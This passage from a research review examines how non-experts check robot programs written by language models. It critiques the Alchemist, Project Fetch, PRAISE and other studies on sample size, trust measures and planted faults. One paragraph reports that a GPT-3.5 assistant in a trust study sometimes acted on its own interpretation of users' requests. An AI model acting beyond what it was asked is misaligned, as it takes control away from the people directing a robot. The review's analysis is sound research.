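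The groups also tended to ask for different programs. Karli and colleagues told participants to have GPT-4 write general functions, which work with any container, but let them choose whether to use these for the task itself. One robotics student asked for a function called `pick_and_pour` that would take the name of a container, pick it up and empty it into the beaker. A life scientist who avoided such functions said, "I prefer providing direct step-by-step instructions to the robot". Karli and colleagues write that the novices chose not to use general functions, but their results list two of the five novices as using them.

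The life scientists spent twice as long debugging. Being able to program may explain some of the difference, but the type of error may matter too. One person in each group had five errors. The robotics student fixed them in 4 minutes by editing the code, while the life scientist needed 32 minutes of prompting. However, all the student's errors were name errors, which in Python usually mean that the code refers to something undefined. The life scientist had errors of four types, including made-up information.

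Sorting the eight people who had errors by the type of error, with Chen and Huang's two classes, shows why this matters.

| Errors in the person's programs | Life scientists' debugging times | Robotics students' debugging times |
|---|---|---|
| Only interpretation errors, which stop the program | 1:20 | 1:24, 4:02, 14:21 |
| At least one execution error, which lets it run but do the wrong thing | 10:35, 24:18, 32:06 | 13:25 |

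Everyone with an execution error spent more than 10 minutes debugging, including the robotics student. Three of the four people with only interpretation errors took about 4 minutes or less. One of them, a life scientist, dealt with a syntax error in 80 seconds without opening the code. Some of the gap between the groups may therefore come from the errors GPT-4 happened to make for them. Eight people are too few to separate the effect of the errors from the effect of expertise.

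These errors came up during the work. Karli and colleagues do not report what errors remained in the final programs, so the equal averages of 1.8 don't show that both groups were equally good at finding faults.

### How much do the averages show?

The lower SUS average among the life scientists depends on one person, who gave Alchemist 12.5 out of 100 and complained that the robot "keeps knocking over things several times". Karli and colleagues attribute the score to failures of the vision system and the motion planner, which were independent of the generated code. But that person also had more code errors than any other life scientist, so the code may have contributed.

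Without the score of 12.5, the life scientists' average rises from 56 to 66.9, close to the students' 68.5. The median is 70 in both groups. The low score is useful evidence of how badly a session can go, but we can infer little from it about whether life scientists in general find Alchemist harder to use than students do.

The similar total times are harder to interpret. Karli and colleagues suggest that each group had an advantage, since the life scientists knew the laboratory task and the students knew code and robots. The breakdown of the time partly fits this explanation. The students spent about 13 minutes less on programming and debugging, but 17 minutes more on things other than using the system, such as thinking and reading the manual. They may have needed that time to understand an unfamiliar recipe, but they could equally have spent it planning a general function or checking the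 program.

One student also took two hours, more than twice as long as any other student. Leaving that person out reduces the students' average from 62 minutes to 47. On the other hand, for two students, the published programming, debugging and other times add up to 12 minutes more than the listed total. If the separate times are right, the students' average was about 67 minutes, slightly longer than the life scientists'.

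Even if every time is correct, individual times varied so much that the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends roughly 40 minutes in either direction. Help from the experimenter may also have narrowed the gap. Participants could get help after 45 minutes, and seven of the ten worked longer than that, but Karli and colleagues do not say how many received it. Opposite strengths are a reasonable guess, but other differences among the ten participants could easily have produced the same times.

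How well the life scientists could program is also in some doubt. Participants rated their coding from 1 (novice) to 5 (expert), and the reported averages are 2.42 for the life scientists and 4.25 for the students. Neither figure can be the average of five whole-number ratings, which must be a multiple of 0.2. The figures do fit seven ratings in the first group and four in the second (17/7 and 17/4), but that would make eleven participants instead of ten. If there were seven life scientists, the reported spread also means that at least one "novice" rated their coding 4 or 5.

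### Which knowledge helps with which fault?

In the Alchemist study, "expert" covers two kinds of expertise, in programming and in robots. Its "novices" had a third kind, knowledge of laboratory work. Each kind should help a person notice different faults.

| Expertise | Faults it should help a person see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | Undefined functions, missing loops and branches, comments that don't match the code | A call to `lift_object`, which the library does not contain |
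| Robots | Wrong units, positions out of reach, unregistered obstacles, dangerous movements | A cylinder's height in centimetres where the planner expects metres |
| The work itself | Steps that are missing, in the wrong order or bad practice | A pipette tip reused on a second sample |

Some faults belong to more than one category. For example, a programmer reading the code or a biologist reading a list of steps could notice the pouring program's missing return step.

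In the Alchemist study, people with more programming expertise repaired faults differently, but the results do not show that they noticed more faults. Programming expertise may matter least for faults that produce an error message, even though these are the most obviously about programming, because even a novice can pass the message to the model. Reading code should be more useful when the program runs without an error, for example to notice that the model has dropped a step but kept the comment describing it. No participant in the Alchemist study had a known fault of this kind to find.

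Being able to read the code also doesn't help much if the user doesn't know the subject. In the data-analysis study, which didn't involve a robot, even experienced Python users who were looking for faults needed hints to find some of them. Someone who worked in the relevant market might have caught the mistake about sub-brands without reading any code.

There is even less evidence about robot expertise. The participants in Sato and colleagues' study who looked in vain for an hourly alarm would have benefited from knowing what their robot could do, but the study had no experts to compare them with. Kim and colleagues suggest that critics especially helped novices, which is plausible because a critic supplies the kind of knowledge about speed and pinch points that a roboticist would have. But they give the 18 participants' ages and genders without their levels of experience, so readers can't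 check whether the less experienced people gained more. Woods and Seifi admitted only people with little or no experience, so they couldn't compare novices with experts either.

The life scientists in the Alchemist study were suitable participants for testing whether knowledge of the work helps, but the task gave them little chance to use it. Everyone received a sheet describing the job. The task used beads, so no reaction could go wrong, and a cylinder that had touched the wrong reagent would have looked the same as a clean one. The two laboratory programs in which Setty and colleagues found a reused pipette tip would make a better test.

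A study could test all three kinds of expertise by planting one fault for each in otherwise correct programs and recruiting people who have only one kind, such as web developers, factory workers who operate robots without coding, and biologists. If the explanation in the table is right, each group should catch its own kind of fault more often than the other groups do. If programmers catch most faults of every kind, training end users to read code would be more useful than the designers of these systems have assumed.

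### When the plan is in ordinary words

The way a system shows its program may determine how much expertise a user needs. In Alchemist, users have to read Python to check the program itself. Merlo, Lagomarsino and Ajoudani (2025), in *A Human-in-the-loop Approach to Robot Action Replanning*, tested a system that replaces the numbers in a robot plan with words. It derives a plan from one video of a person doing a task, and the user corrects the plan by talking to GPT-4o.

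The plan is a behaviour tree in which each position has three labels: the nearest named point on an object, the height, and the rotation. For example, the final position of a cup on a plate could be "plate center, touching, turning 90°". Software sets the height label by comparing the heights of the moving object and the named point. If they differ by more than 1 cm, the label is "above" or "below". Otherwise, it is "touching".

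A trial by one of the researchers shows how this helps with a fault that would normally require knowledge of robots. The system had misjudged the height of a jug in the video, so the plan put the jug's spout below the rim of the glass during pouring. When the robot followed the plan, the jug hit the glass. The word "below" is plainly wrong for a jug that has to pour into a glass, whereas a wrong height written as a number would have looked like any other coordinate. The researcher asked the robot to pour without touching the glass, and GPT-4o changed the label to "above".

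GPT-4o can also supply some knowledge of robots. In a second task, the robot had to wipe a tray with a sponge, but the plan from the video made it alternately lift the sponge off the tray and press down with more than 60 newtons of force, about the weight of a 6 kg object. After the researcher explained that the robot was supposed to be cleaning a tray with a sponge, GPT-4o set every cleaning position to "touching" and made the arm less stiff so that it would press more gently. The researcher had not mentioned stiffness, but GPT-4o's standing instructions were to choose a stiffness level for tasks that involve contact.

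Ten people then used the system to extend a cleaning movement to the whole tray. Four of them had never programmed a robot. All ten got a working plan, after an average of 2.4 requests.

The four newcomers each instructed the robot differently. One gave a single exact command that listed the points to wipe in order. Another gave similar details in two steps, a third added one point per request, and the fourth asked the robot in general terms to finish cleaning. Each approach also appeared among the experienced participants. Requests seemed to divide more by background in Alchemist, but the tray task was short and gave nobody a reason to write a reusable function.

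Participants also noticed bad changes. They rated 3 of the 24 revisions unsatisfactory because GPT-4o had altered the plan in ways that made no sense. They then restored the previous version and tried again. They rated another 4 as only partly right. The experimenter, who reviewed every request and the resulting plan, agreed with them in most cases.

In one of the disagreements, a newcomer was only partly satisfied with a plan that lacked two positions needed to clean the tray. The experimenter thought the plan was satisfactory because the newcomer had not asked for those positions. The newcomer may have misjudged whose mistake it was, but noticed that the plan was incomplete, and noticing this is what keeps a bad program from being run on the robot.

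These results are encouraging for novices, but expertise could still make a difference. With four people in one group and six in the other, only a very large difference would have been detectable, and cleaning a tray requires no specialist knowledge. The newcomers had never programmed a robot, but they may have had other technical experience, including programming. The system gave users no simulation, so they judged the plan by reading it.

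*Gesture First, LLM-Assisted Voice Complement* (2025) suggests the same about direct control, in which a person moves a robot without creating a program. Participants used hand gestures to steer a robot through a virtual copy of it. With gestures alone, roboticists finished in 195 seconds on average and other people in 231, a large effect (d = 0.93). When participants could also use voice commands interpreted by a language model, the two groups took about the same time. This benefit may not extend to checking a program, though, because a person steering a robot sees each mistake as it happens.

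### Programmers with an unfamiliar robot

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) separates programming expertise from robot expertise more clearly than Alchemist does, because its participants were eight of the AI company's researchers and engineers, none with extensive robotics experience. In August 2025, they tried to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball. The organisers randomly assigned four of them to a team that could use the company's model Claude and four to a team that could not.

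The teams first steered their robot dogs with the manufacturer's controller. Next they had to connect their own computers, get data from the camera and the lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light), and write a program for driving the dog. Finally, they had to write a program that let the dog find and fetch the ball by itself.

The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team completed six. Neither team got the dog to fetch the ball by itself, though the Claude team's dog could find the ball, walk to it and push it around. In a follow-up reported in *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) had a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, attempt the programming tasks alone. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first instruction and approved the model's commands.

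| Result | Team without Claude | Team with Claude | Claude Opus 4.7 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for four tasks that both teams completed | 361 min | 181 min | 9 min 35 s |
| Lines of code | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |
| Dog fetched the ball by itself | No | No | No |

Claude helped most by supplying knowledge about the robot. There are several ways to connect to this model of robot dog, and some of the information online is wrong. The team without Claude believed a false claim, gave up on the easiest method and made so little progress that the organisers gave them a hint. Without the hint, the gap between the teams would probably have been wider.

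The team without Claude was quicker at two other tasks, writing the driving program and tracking the dog's position. Its driving program was clumsier because the driver saw only occasional still pictures, while the other team had live video. People on both teams guessed that the team without Claude would do better in a quiz about the robot's software library. No one gave them the quiz, but a team that has worked through 1,136 lines of its own code probably knows the library better than one with 10,309 lines written largely by a model.

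The team with Claude also nearly had an accident. Its program set the robot dog to walk forward at 1 metre per second for 5 seconds, but the other team was sitting less than 5 metres away. The dog headed straight for them, and an organiser grabbed it and switched it off before it hit anyone.

Anthropic attributes the near-accident to human error in the arithmetic. The program ran as written, and someone reading the code would have found the problem only by multiplying the speed by the duration and comparing that distance with the space in the room, which takes no knowledge of robots. An experienced roboticist might still have avoided it by habitually testing an unfamiliar robot for one second at low speed first. The near-accident doesn't show that using Claude was riskier than working without it, because the other team had not yet connected to its dog and so could not have made the same mistake.

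The team with Claude had a similar problem. Its ball was green, so the team trained the dog's software to detect green balls. This worked in testing, but at first the dog could not pick out the ball on the patch of fake grass where it was supposed to bring it, because the grass was green too. Everyone on the team had seen the grass in the first part of the experiment, so they knew enough to foresee the problem but did not think to use that knowledge. The same could happen just as easily to a biologist who knows the protocol well.

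Noticing a fault did not always lead to a quick repair either, even though the team's members programmed for a living or did technical research. At one point their map of the dog's movements was correct except that the coordinates were flipped. Instead of flipping them back, they switched to a different method, and they fixed the first one only after the second failed.

The experiment compared only two teams on a single day, and Anthropic was testing its own product on its own employees. These employees used Claude every day, so the team without it had also lost its normal way of working. People new to AI might have gained less from Claude and missed it less. The results are therefore better evidence of how a model can make up for skilled programmers' lack of robot knowledge than of how well a pharmacist or a cook would do.

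Robotics expertise still seemed to help with the last part of the task. Opus 4.7 could position the robot dog behind the ball but could not control the push well enough to bring the ball back. A researcher with more robotics experience than the original volunteers programmed the dog to fetch it, but this was only one person, who may also have had more time. Ilie and colleagues think it very likely that current models could manage the task with more time and supporting software.

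Human expertise also served a different purpose in the follow-up. In 2025, participants had to get the robot working, whereas in 2026 the researcher mainly approved commands that the model had chosen. Someone without technical knowledge could also approve commands, but this protects people near the robot only if that person can recognise a dangerous one.

### Novices also differ from one another

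A comparison between novices and experts can hide large differences within each group. All 14 people who tried Robo-Blocks were beginning programmers, yet some opened no hints while assembling their programs and one opened 12. Sato and colleagues sorted participants by how much they relied on GPT-4o. Two depended on its hints while programming, and four worked independently of them.

Some participants also relied on the model more at one stage than at another. Two of the four who programmed independently had worked closely with the model when inventing a story for the robot. One of the two who depended on hints had written parts of the story without help. Being a novice therefore does not predict how far someone will trust the model with a particular task.

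Studies of programming without robots give no clear answer about experience either. *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (2025), a paper about data science, reviews earlier studies. In some, prior programming experience significantly helped people who worked with language models. Others found no significant effect, and some found that experts did worse with AI. The paper also points out that researchers usually measure expertise by asking people how much programming they have done, which leaves out what they know about the subject of the program.

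Designers still have little evidence for matching a robot interface to a user's background. Schroder and colleagues suggest that experienced people may prefer to set low-level details such as positions, while novices may prefer to work at a higher level. This fits how Alchemist's two groups tended to repair their programs, but Schroder and colleagues tested only non-experts. A system that hides all the numbers from novices might also hide one that a biologist needs, such as the height from which the robot drops a sample tube.

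## What do the studies measure, and how firm are the results?

The robot studies mostly measure whether people finish a task and what they think of the system. A search found no study that gave people both correct and faulty robot programs written by a language model and counted how many of each they accepted. Most studies also have so few participants that they can reliably detect only very large differences between systems.

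### What the usual measures miss

A user who misses a fault in a robot program can have a better completion time, and give better scores for usability, workload and trust, than one who finds it. In a hypothetical case, two biologists ask a robot to prepare some samples and get the same program, which reuses a pipette tip. One watches the arm finish, accepts the program after five minutes and rates the system highly. The other spends 20 minutes reading the steps, finds the reused tip, struggles to get it fixed and rates the system as tiring and hard to trust.

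Studies of programming without robots have much the same gap. Etsenake and Nagappan (2024), in *Understanding the Human-LLM Dynamic*, reviewed 88 studies of people programming with language models and found two main objective measures of human performance: how quickly people worked and how much they learned. Other studies graded the finished code, but a grade doesn't show whether the person noticed the code's faults.

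Trust scores are especially easy to misread, because higher trust is an improvement only if the robot is reliable. In *Improved Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration with ChatGPT*, Ye, You and Du (2023) had 15 people fasten a plate to a workpiece in virtual reality while a robot arm fetched the tools. Each person used two versions of the robot in random order. One accepted only fixed phrases such as "move forward". The other used GPT-3.5 to interpret ordinary speech and could ask questions. Participants trusted the GPT-3.5 version more, found it less demanding and finished faster with it, all with p < 0.001.

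Some of that trust was probably deserved, because the assistant still interpreted requests correctly when the speech recognition turned "screw" into "school" and "driller" into "jeweler". But the experiment did not test whether people trusted the robot only when it was right. Ye and colleagues planted no mistakes, and they measured performance by completion time and participants' own ratings. They could have made the robot sometimes fetch the wrong tool, and recorded whether people stopped it and whether their trust fell. They also noticed that the assistant sometimes acted on its own interpretation of a request, which is when high trust could do harm.

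### What a direct measure needs

Researchers need a mix of sound programs and programs with planted faults to measure checking directly. Participants decide whether to accept each program before the robot runs it, and name the fault in any program they reject. The researchers then report the share of faults found and the share of sound programs wrongly rejected. The second figure is needed because someone who rejected every program would otherwise get a perfect score.

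Suppose 20 people check programs with system A and another 20 with system B. Each person sees four faulty programs and six sound ones. The results below are invented.

| Result | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty programs rejected for the right reason | 48 of 80 (60%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Sound programs rejected | 12 of 120 (10%) | 48 of 120 (40%) |
| Gap between the two | 50 points | 40 points |

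If people checked 1,000 programs in daily use, 50 of them faulty, with system A they would catch 30 faulty programs, miss 20 and reject 95 sound ones. With system B they would miss only 10 but reject 380 sound ones. The extra rejections might be acceptable for a robot that feeds somebody but a nuisance for one that moves boxes behind a fence.

Researchers already score automatic checkers of robot code this way. *SafePlan* (2025) reports how often a checker flags faulty code, then subtracts its false positive rate.

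The faults also need to be believable. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, used five plans from GPT-4o, three with one plausible error each and two with none. All participants saw the same plans, which avoids a problem in the Alchemist study, where GPT-4 made different errors for different people.

Some of the planted flaws should be missing steps, because people seem to overlook omissions. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, business users more often flagged something wrong in the AI's explanation than something missing from it, despite warnings and a bonus for good performance. They also missed some explicit flaws. In one task, the AI had to work out the effect of setting a price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000. Five of ten people noticed, compared with eight of nine when the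 researchers divided the explanation into clear steps. Every task had at least one flaw, though, so the study can't show how often these people would have rejected a sound analysis.

### How people do when the right answer is known

The closest robot study involved no language model and predates most of the systems in this field. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, gave 62 people sets of rules for simulated robots playing capture the flag on a grid and asked whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win. Participants earned money for each correct answer.

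Participants judged the rule sets correctly 45% of the time. Half of the sets were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to answer "valid", and were usually wrong about rules that allowed the robots to lose. They also had to explain why a set was invalid, which made the task harder than answering yes or no. Translating the formulas into indented English or drawing them as a decision tree made no significant difference, so plain wording may not be enough when the logic is difficult.

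*Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (2025) is also close to this topic, but its 28 participants reacted to a robot's errors during assembly and packing rather than reviewing a program beforehand.

Programmers also have trouble checking what a model writes. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026), 86 Python programmers judged short checks that a model had written to test whether a function's result was correct. They recognised 49% of the incorrect checks and wrongly rejected 26% of the correct ones, a gap of only 23 points, and were about equally confident in both cases. Poor explanations made them more confident than no explanation did, which is worrying for end users who have little else to rely on.

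To study how people miss faults, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six Python tasks each to do with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, they planted a fault that the supplied tests did not catch. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 such faults. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when adding up a bill. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen that the balance was not zero.

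In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required tests, but in only 35 did a targeted check produce evidence that could reveal the fault. In five of those 35, the participant did not realise what the evidence meant. In a robot study, counting how often people replayed the simulation could overstate how well they checked if the replays did not show the fault.

Participants' confidence was also a poor guide to whether they had fixed a fault, since they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases in which the fault remained. The six beginners fixed 17% of the faults and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%, which is some evidence that programming expertise helps with faults in code.

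The choice of fault mattered even more, with success ranging from 8% in one task to 75% in another. The overall figure of 39% therefore depends heavily on which faults the researchers planted. A robot study would need several examples of each kind of fault, such as missing steps, wrong units and unsafe paths, for its detection rate to generalise.

### What nine people per group can show

Researchers usually plan a study so that it would find a real difference at least four times in five. For two separate groups of n people, the smallest effect that meets this standard is roughly:

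d = 2.8 × √(2 / n)

The 2.8 in the formula is the sum of 1.96, for the usual significance test, and 0.84, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With nine people per group, as in RoboCritics, the formula gives 1.3 standard deviations, and a more exact calculation for small samples gives about 1.4. An effect of 0.8 already counts as large. Scores in the breakfast task had a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, so the true gap between groups would have had to be almost four points on a ten-point scale for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

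With groups this small, a medium effect of 0.5 would reach significance only about one time in six. Detecting it four times in five would take 64 people per group. Kim and colleagues conclude that critics made programs more reliable "without degrading usability, satisfaction, or workload", but their study would probably have missed a moderate increase in workload.

Small studies also tend to exaggerate the effects they find. With nine participants per group, the observed difference has to be at least 1.0 standard deviation to be significant. If the true benefit were 0.5 standard deviations, any study that found a significant benefit would overestimate it by at least a factor of two. The effects of about 1.2 standard deviations in RoboCritics are therefore better evidence that critics help than of how much they help.

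The SHRIMP study was more sensitive because all 35 people tried every version. A comparison of two versions could usually detect a difference about half as large as its standard deviation across people. But Schroder and colleagues compared each pair of the three versions on six main measures, making 18 comparisons. Even if the versions were the same, they could expect about one significant result by chance. They found three. Two of these, greater control and greater transparency, are more credible because they had been predicted before the team saw the data.

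### Zero accidents in 54 runs

A small study says even less about rare accidents. The participants in RoboCritics did three tasks each, or 54 in all. Suppose each of the 54 programs ran once on a real arm and nobody got hurt. If the true accident rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no accident would still be:

0.95⁵⁴ ≈ 0.06

A perfect record is therefore compatible with a true accident rate of about 5%. At that rate, a laboratory that ran 20 such programs a day would average about one accident a day. As a rule of thumb, after n runs without an accident, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 accident-free runs, and ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000.

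This calculation assumes that the runs are independent, meaning that the result of one gives no information about another. Three programs by the same person don't meet that condition. Someone who assumes that the robot works in a cage may ignore its speed all three times. A common correction estimates how many independent runs the data are worth:

independent runs = total runs / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

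Here m is the number of runs per person, and r measures how alike one person's results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If r is 0.5, the 54 runs give as much information as 27 independent runs, and the accident rate could be about 10%. If r is 1, they give as much as 18, one per person, and the rate could be about 15%. We would learn little about the next person's program by running a single saved program 54 times.

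Comparisons are also less certain when the same person contributes more than one case. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with sound code came in between. Those 35 cases came from 18 people. A test that treated every case as independent gave p = 0.023, while one that grouped each person's cases together gave p = 0.046. The second result is still just below the usual threshold of 0.05, but the evidence is weaker than the number of cases suggests.

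### What newer models change

The robot studies used models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, often GPT-4 or GPT-4o. Models available in late 2026 are much stronger, so the number of faults participants faced is a poor guide to what users would face now. Some comparisons between systems may also be out of date. For example, SkillComposer's reviewing model mostly fixed programs that stopped after a step or two, and a current model might not write such programs in the first place.

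Findings about what people can notice should stay valid longer, because an excessive speed is just as hard to spot whichever model wrote the program. A better model also can't account for a flask that nobody has entered in the scene, unless it receives images of the bench.

A stronger model may also fail in a different way. In Dicke's (2026) master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Navigating Task Complexity*, 226 people new to the method wrote navigation requests for a robot. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which answers directly, produced more plans that risked a collision. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons before it answers, followed the safety rules more strictly and tended to refuse tasks beyond its ability, and a refusal is much easier for a user to notice than an unsafe plan.

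Gemini 2.5 Pro still did worse as tasks became more complex, and users then had to supply more of the plan. Flash-Lite is also a smaller and cheaper model, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. Both models are now old, but the comparison suggests that repeating an earlier user study with a current model would change the kinds of faults people see and how many they see.

### Do people check less carefully when faults are rare?

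Research on other kinds of automation suggests that people get worse at catching failures when the automation usually works. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises evidence that people watching for a signal miss it more often as it becomes rarer and the watch gets longer. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) describes the same pattern as automation becomes more reliable, although researchers disagree about how to define the complacency that might explain it. According to *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025), more automation improves routine work but makes people worse at monitoring and at responding to failures.

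Users of language models describe something similar. In interviews before the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, one person said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." The number of faults people caught fell from 12 of 24 to 1 of 11 after just one fault-free task. This fits that description, but the 11 cases came from only six people.

A user checking a robot program makes one decision at a definite moment, unlike someone watching a control panel for hours. A button labeled "run on the robot" might be enough to make the user look again, but no robot study has tested this.

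Careful checking is also less rewarding when faults are rare. With system A's invented rates, if only 10 in 1,000 programs were faulty, people would correctly reject 6 faulty programs and wrongly reject 99 sound ones. About 16 of every 17 rejections would be false alarms, and people might understandably stop checking.

A better model can reduce the number of faults that get through even if people become less attentive. Suppose 20% of programs are faulty and people catch 60% of those, so that 8 faulty programs in 100 get through. If a new model halves the fault rate to 10%, more faulty programs will get through only if people catch fewer than 20% of them. If the fault rate falls below 8%, fewer will get through even if nobody checks at all. However, this calculation counts every fault as equally serious, and people may give a more reliable robot more dangerous work.

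An experiment with many planted faults would probably overestimate how well people check in daily use. After learning that they had missed a fault, one of the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* suspected "there might be a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly. An experiment would avoid this if its faults were as rare as they might be with a current model, but it would need far more data. If one program in 100 were faulty, 20 people would each have to check 100 programs to give about 20 chances to catch a fault.

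## Do the results hold for people at work?

It is too early to tell from the two studies closest to ordinary work. Gargioni and colleagues tested PRAISE with people from pharmacies and laboratories, but they never saw a robot move. A German experiment used a real robot arm on a mock assembly line, but its participants were probably not production workers. Participants in both studies gave favourable ratings, but neither study measured whether they found faults in the programs they approved.

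Other studies have similar gaps. The life scientists who tried Alchemist knew laboratory work, but their task in the study was pouring beads. The people who directed SkillComposer's care robot were not carers.

### Programming a robot to fill capsules

Pharmacists make some medicines themselves, for example when a patient is allergic to an ingredient in the factory-made version. To make capsules, they weigh and mix the ingredients, fill the capsules in a machine that holds them in a grid, and move them to a bottle or tin. Gargioni and colleagues want a robot to do everything after the weighing. In *Exploring the Adoption of Collaborative Robots for the Preparation of Galenic Formulations*, Gargioni, Fogli and Baroni (2025) explain that a robot producing small batches may need reprogramming several times a week or even several times a day. It would be impractical for a pharmacy to call in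 an engineer each time.

The abstract of the PRAISE study describes the nine participants as pharmacists, but only six are listed as pharmacists in the list of participants. The others are a nursing assistant who works in a pharmacy and two doctoral students, one in virology and one in chemistry. All nine were between 24 and 45 years old and had one to 18 years of experience in their current roles. They rated their knowledge of these preparations at 3.6 out of 5 on average, although the nursing assistant gave a 1.

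Each session took place by video call and lasted 30 to 40 minutes, including an introduction of about five minutes. A researcher watched and asked participants to think aloud while they did five tasks:

1. Define a mixing action that lasts 60 seconds at medium speed, with a spatula moving in a cross pattern.
2. Define a capsule grid with five rows and five columns.
3. Create a preparation in the chat from these two items and a new container, then confirm the chat's summary.
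4. Check the preparation in the block view, then change the time to 120 seconds, the spatula to a pestle and the grid to six by six.
5. Create another preparation in the block view, without the chat.

In real use, some of these tasks require the user to move the robot's arm to the right height and save the position, or to photograph the grid with the robot's camera. In the study, clicking the buttons for these steps loaded stored data, so nobody could save a wrong height or take a blurred photograph. Gargioni and colleagues used stored data because they had trouble finding pharmacists willing to travel to their robotics laboratory.

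Participants completed the tasks without major problems. The fourth task, in which they were told to check that every detail was right, came closest to measuring how well people find faults. But the researchers did not plant any errors or report how many preparations contained one. Someone who glanced at the blocks would have got the same result as someone who compared every value with the task sheet. The sheet also supplied the correct values, whereas a pharmacist at work has to know whether 60 seconds is long enough to mix a particular powder.

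### What a fixed template prevents

PRAISE's language model only fills in a form, and the developers' template turns the form into robot commands. Gargioni and Fogli used the same arrangement earlier for a robot that picks up objects and puts them down elsewhere (*Integrating ChatGPT with Blockly for End-User Development of Robot Tasks*, 2024).

This rules out many of the faults that Chen and Huang found in 2023. The model can't call a function that doesn't exist, or leave out the step that puts a cylinder back, because it doesn't choose the functions or the movements. One participant described the storage stage first and still got a correct preparation, presumably because the template fixes the order of the stages.

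The model can still enter a wrong value, such as 600 seconds instead of 60, or pick the wrong grid. The blocks or their details show these mistakes in terms a pharmacist understands. The pharmacist can see that the grid has the wrong number of holes without knowing what a coordinate means.

The faults a pharmacist can't see are in the template and the set-up. If the developers' program lowered the spatula too far, every preparation would have the same fault, but the blocks would still look correct. Gargioni and colleagues assume that objects stay in fixed positions and that experts have calibrated the robot. They also rely on the robot to stop by itself if something gets in its way.

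The blocks also leave out the ingredients, which the pharmacist weighs by hand and the researchers do not send to the model. A pharmacist would be well placed to catch a wrong powder or dose, but the mistake would not show up in the program.

A more flexible template leaves more room for error. The version Gargioni described later in 2025, which includes a simulated copy of the robot, accepts loops and conditions. For example, a technician can tell the robot to shake a test tube only after somebody touches the arm. The chat allows only two levels of nesting, such as a loop inside a condition, because people find deeper logic hard to put into words. Users can nest to any depth in the block view.

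In the simulation, the user has to say whether the condition is true or false, so testing both branches takes two runs. Gargioni describes the pharmacy tests as preliminary and says researchers still need to study the newer version with non-programmers.

### Where participants got stuck

Three of the nine participants did not know how to begin the chat, and one asked, "What should I tell it?" The page showed two messages explaining what to do, but participants ignored them because the messages had been there from the start and looked like part of the layout.

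Three people named their mixing action "Mixing". The chat replied that it would use the Mixing action for the Mixing step, which was correct but sounded like a mistake. Participants looked at the side panel to see what had happened, and one said, "I messed up." This is a small sign that people check when a reply looks odd, but it doesn't show what they would do if a wrong reply looked normal.

The model was also supposed to guide people through each stage, but it sometimes stopped without giving the next step. Three people asked the researcher what to do next, and the researcher told them to ask the chat. A pharmacist working alone would have to think of that without help.

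Sometimes the model also didn't give the final summary until the user asked about the next step. The software could avoid this by producing the summary from the completed form, as it already does with the blocks.

After the session, participants rated the system from −3 to 3 on the User Experience Questionnaire. Dependability averaged 2.11 and attractiveness 2.04, both in the "excellent" range compared with other products. Ease of understanding scored lowest but was still above average.

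The dependability score reflects how predictable and secure people find a system, and how well it matches their expectations. Six participants chose to write in Italian and were pleased that the chat understood them, and another was impressed that it coped with misspellings. Such experiences could produce a high score even though nobody had seen whether the robot would mix the powder properly.

Gargioni and colleagues write that their instructions to the model completely prevented nonsensical or wrong answers in the study. But each of the nine participants created only one preparation in the chat. Even with no failures in nine attempts, the true failure rate could be as high as 28%.

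Most of the participants were also fairly young. Two worried about how older colleagues would manage. One of them was by far the youngest in a laboratory where the others were nearly 50.

### An assembly line with an easier task

The German experiment used a physical robot and had more participants. In *Neuroergonomic Signatures of Improved Human–Robot Collaboration in LLM‑Supported Industrial Workflows*, Trapero, Robin and colleagues (2026) recruited 29 people with an average age of 27. The paper reports the participants' age, sex and health but not their jobs.

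Participants put coloured batteries into slots at four stations, with 15 seconds at each, and went round the stations ten times in each of two conditions. In one condition, the robot's program covered only two stations. At those two, the screen showed a picture for the participant to copy, and the arm took the finished piece away. At the other two, the screen gave a target score and participants had to choose batteries by mental arithmetic. The arm stood idle there, and an assistant collected the pieces.

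In the other condition, participants typed a request to add the missing stations, and GPT-4o-mini wrote a new program. The arm then served all four stations, and the screen showed a picture at each one. Each participant did both conditions, in counterbalanced order.

| Average | Program for two stations | Program extended by GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces with errors | 27.9% | 1.0% |
| Mental demand (0 to 100) | 73.3 | 28.8 |
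| Effort (0 to 100) | 73.3 | 35.4 |
| Frustration (0 to 100) | 60.5 | 20.7 |
| Heart rate (beats per minute) | 93.2 | 90.1 |
| Blinks per minute | 18.0 | 16.2 |

All these differences were statistically significant. Trapero and colleagues conclude that programming in ordinary language reduces the strain on workers.

The results do not support that conclusion, because the new program also removed the arithmetic. The researchers assumed that a system programmed for a station would do the calculations there. An engineer's program for all four stations would have brought the same relief. The experiment mainly shows that copying a picture is easier than doing arithmetic under time pressure.

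The error rates fit this explanation. If people made mistakes with 1% of the pictures in both conditions, they must have got about 55% of the arithmetic pieces wrong in the first condition to reach its average of 27.9%.

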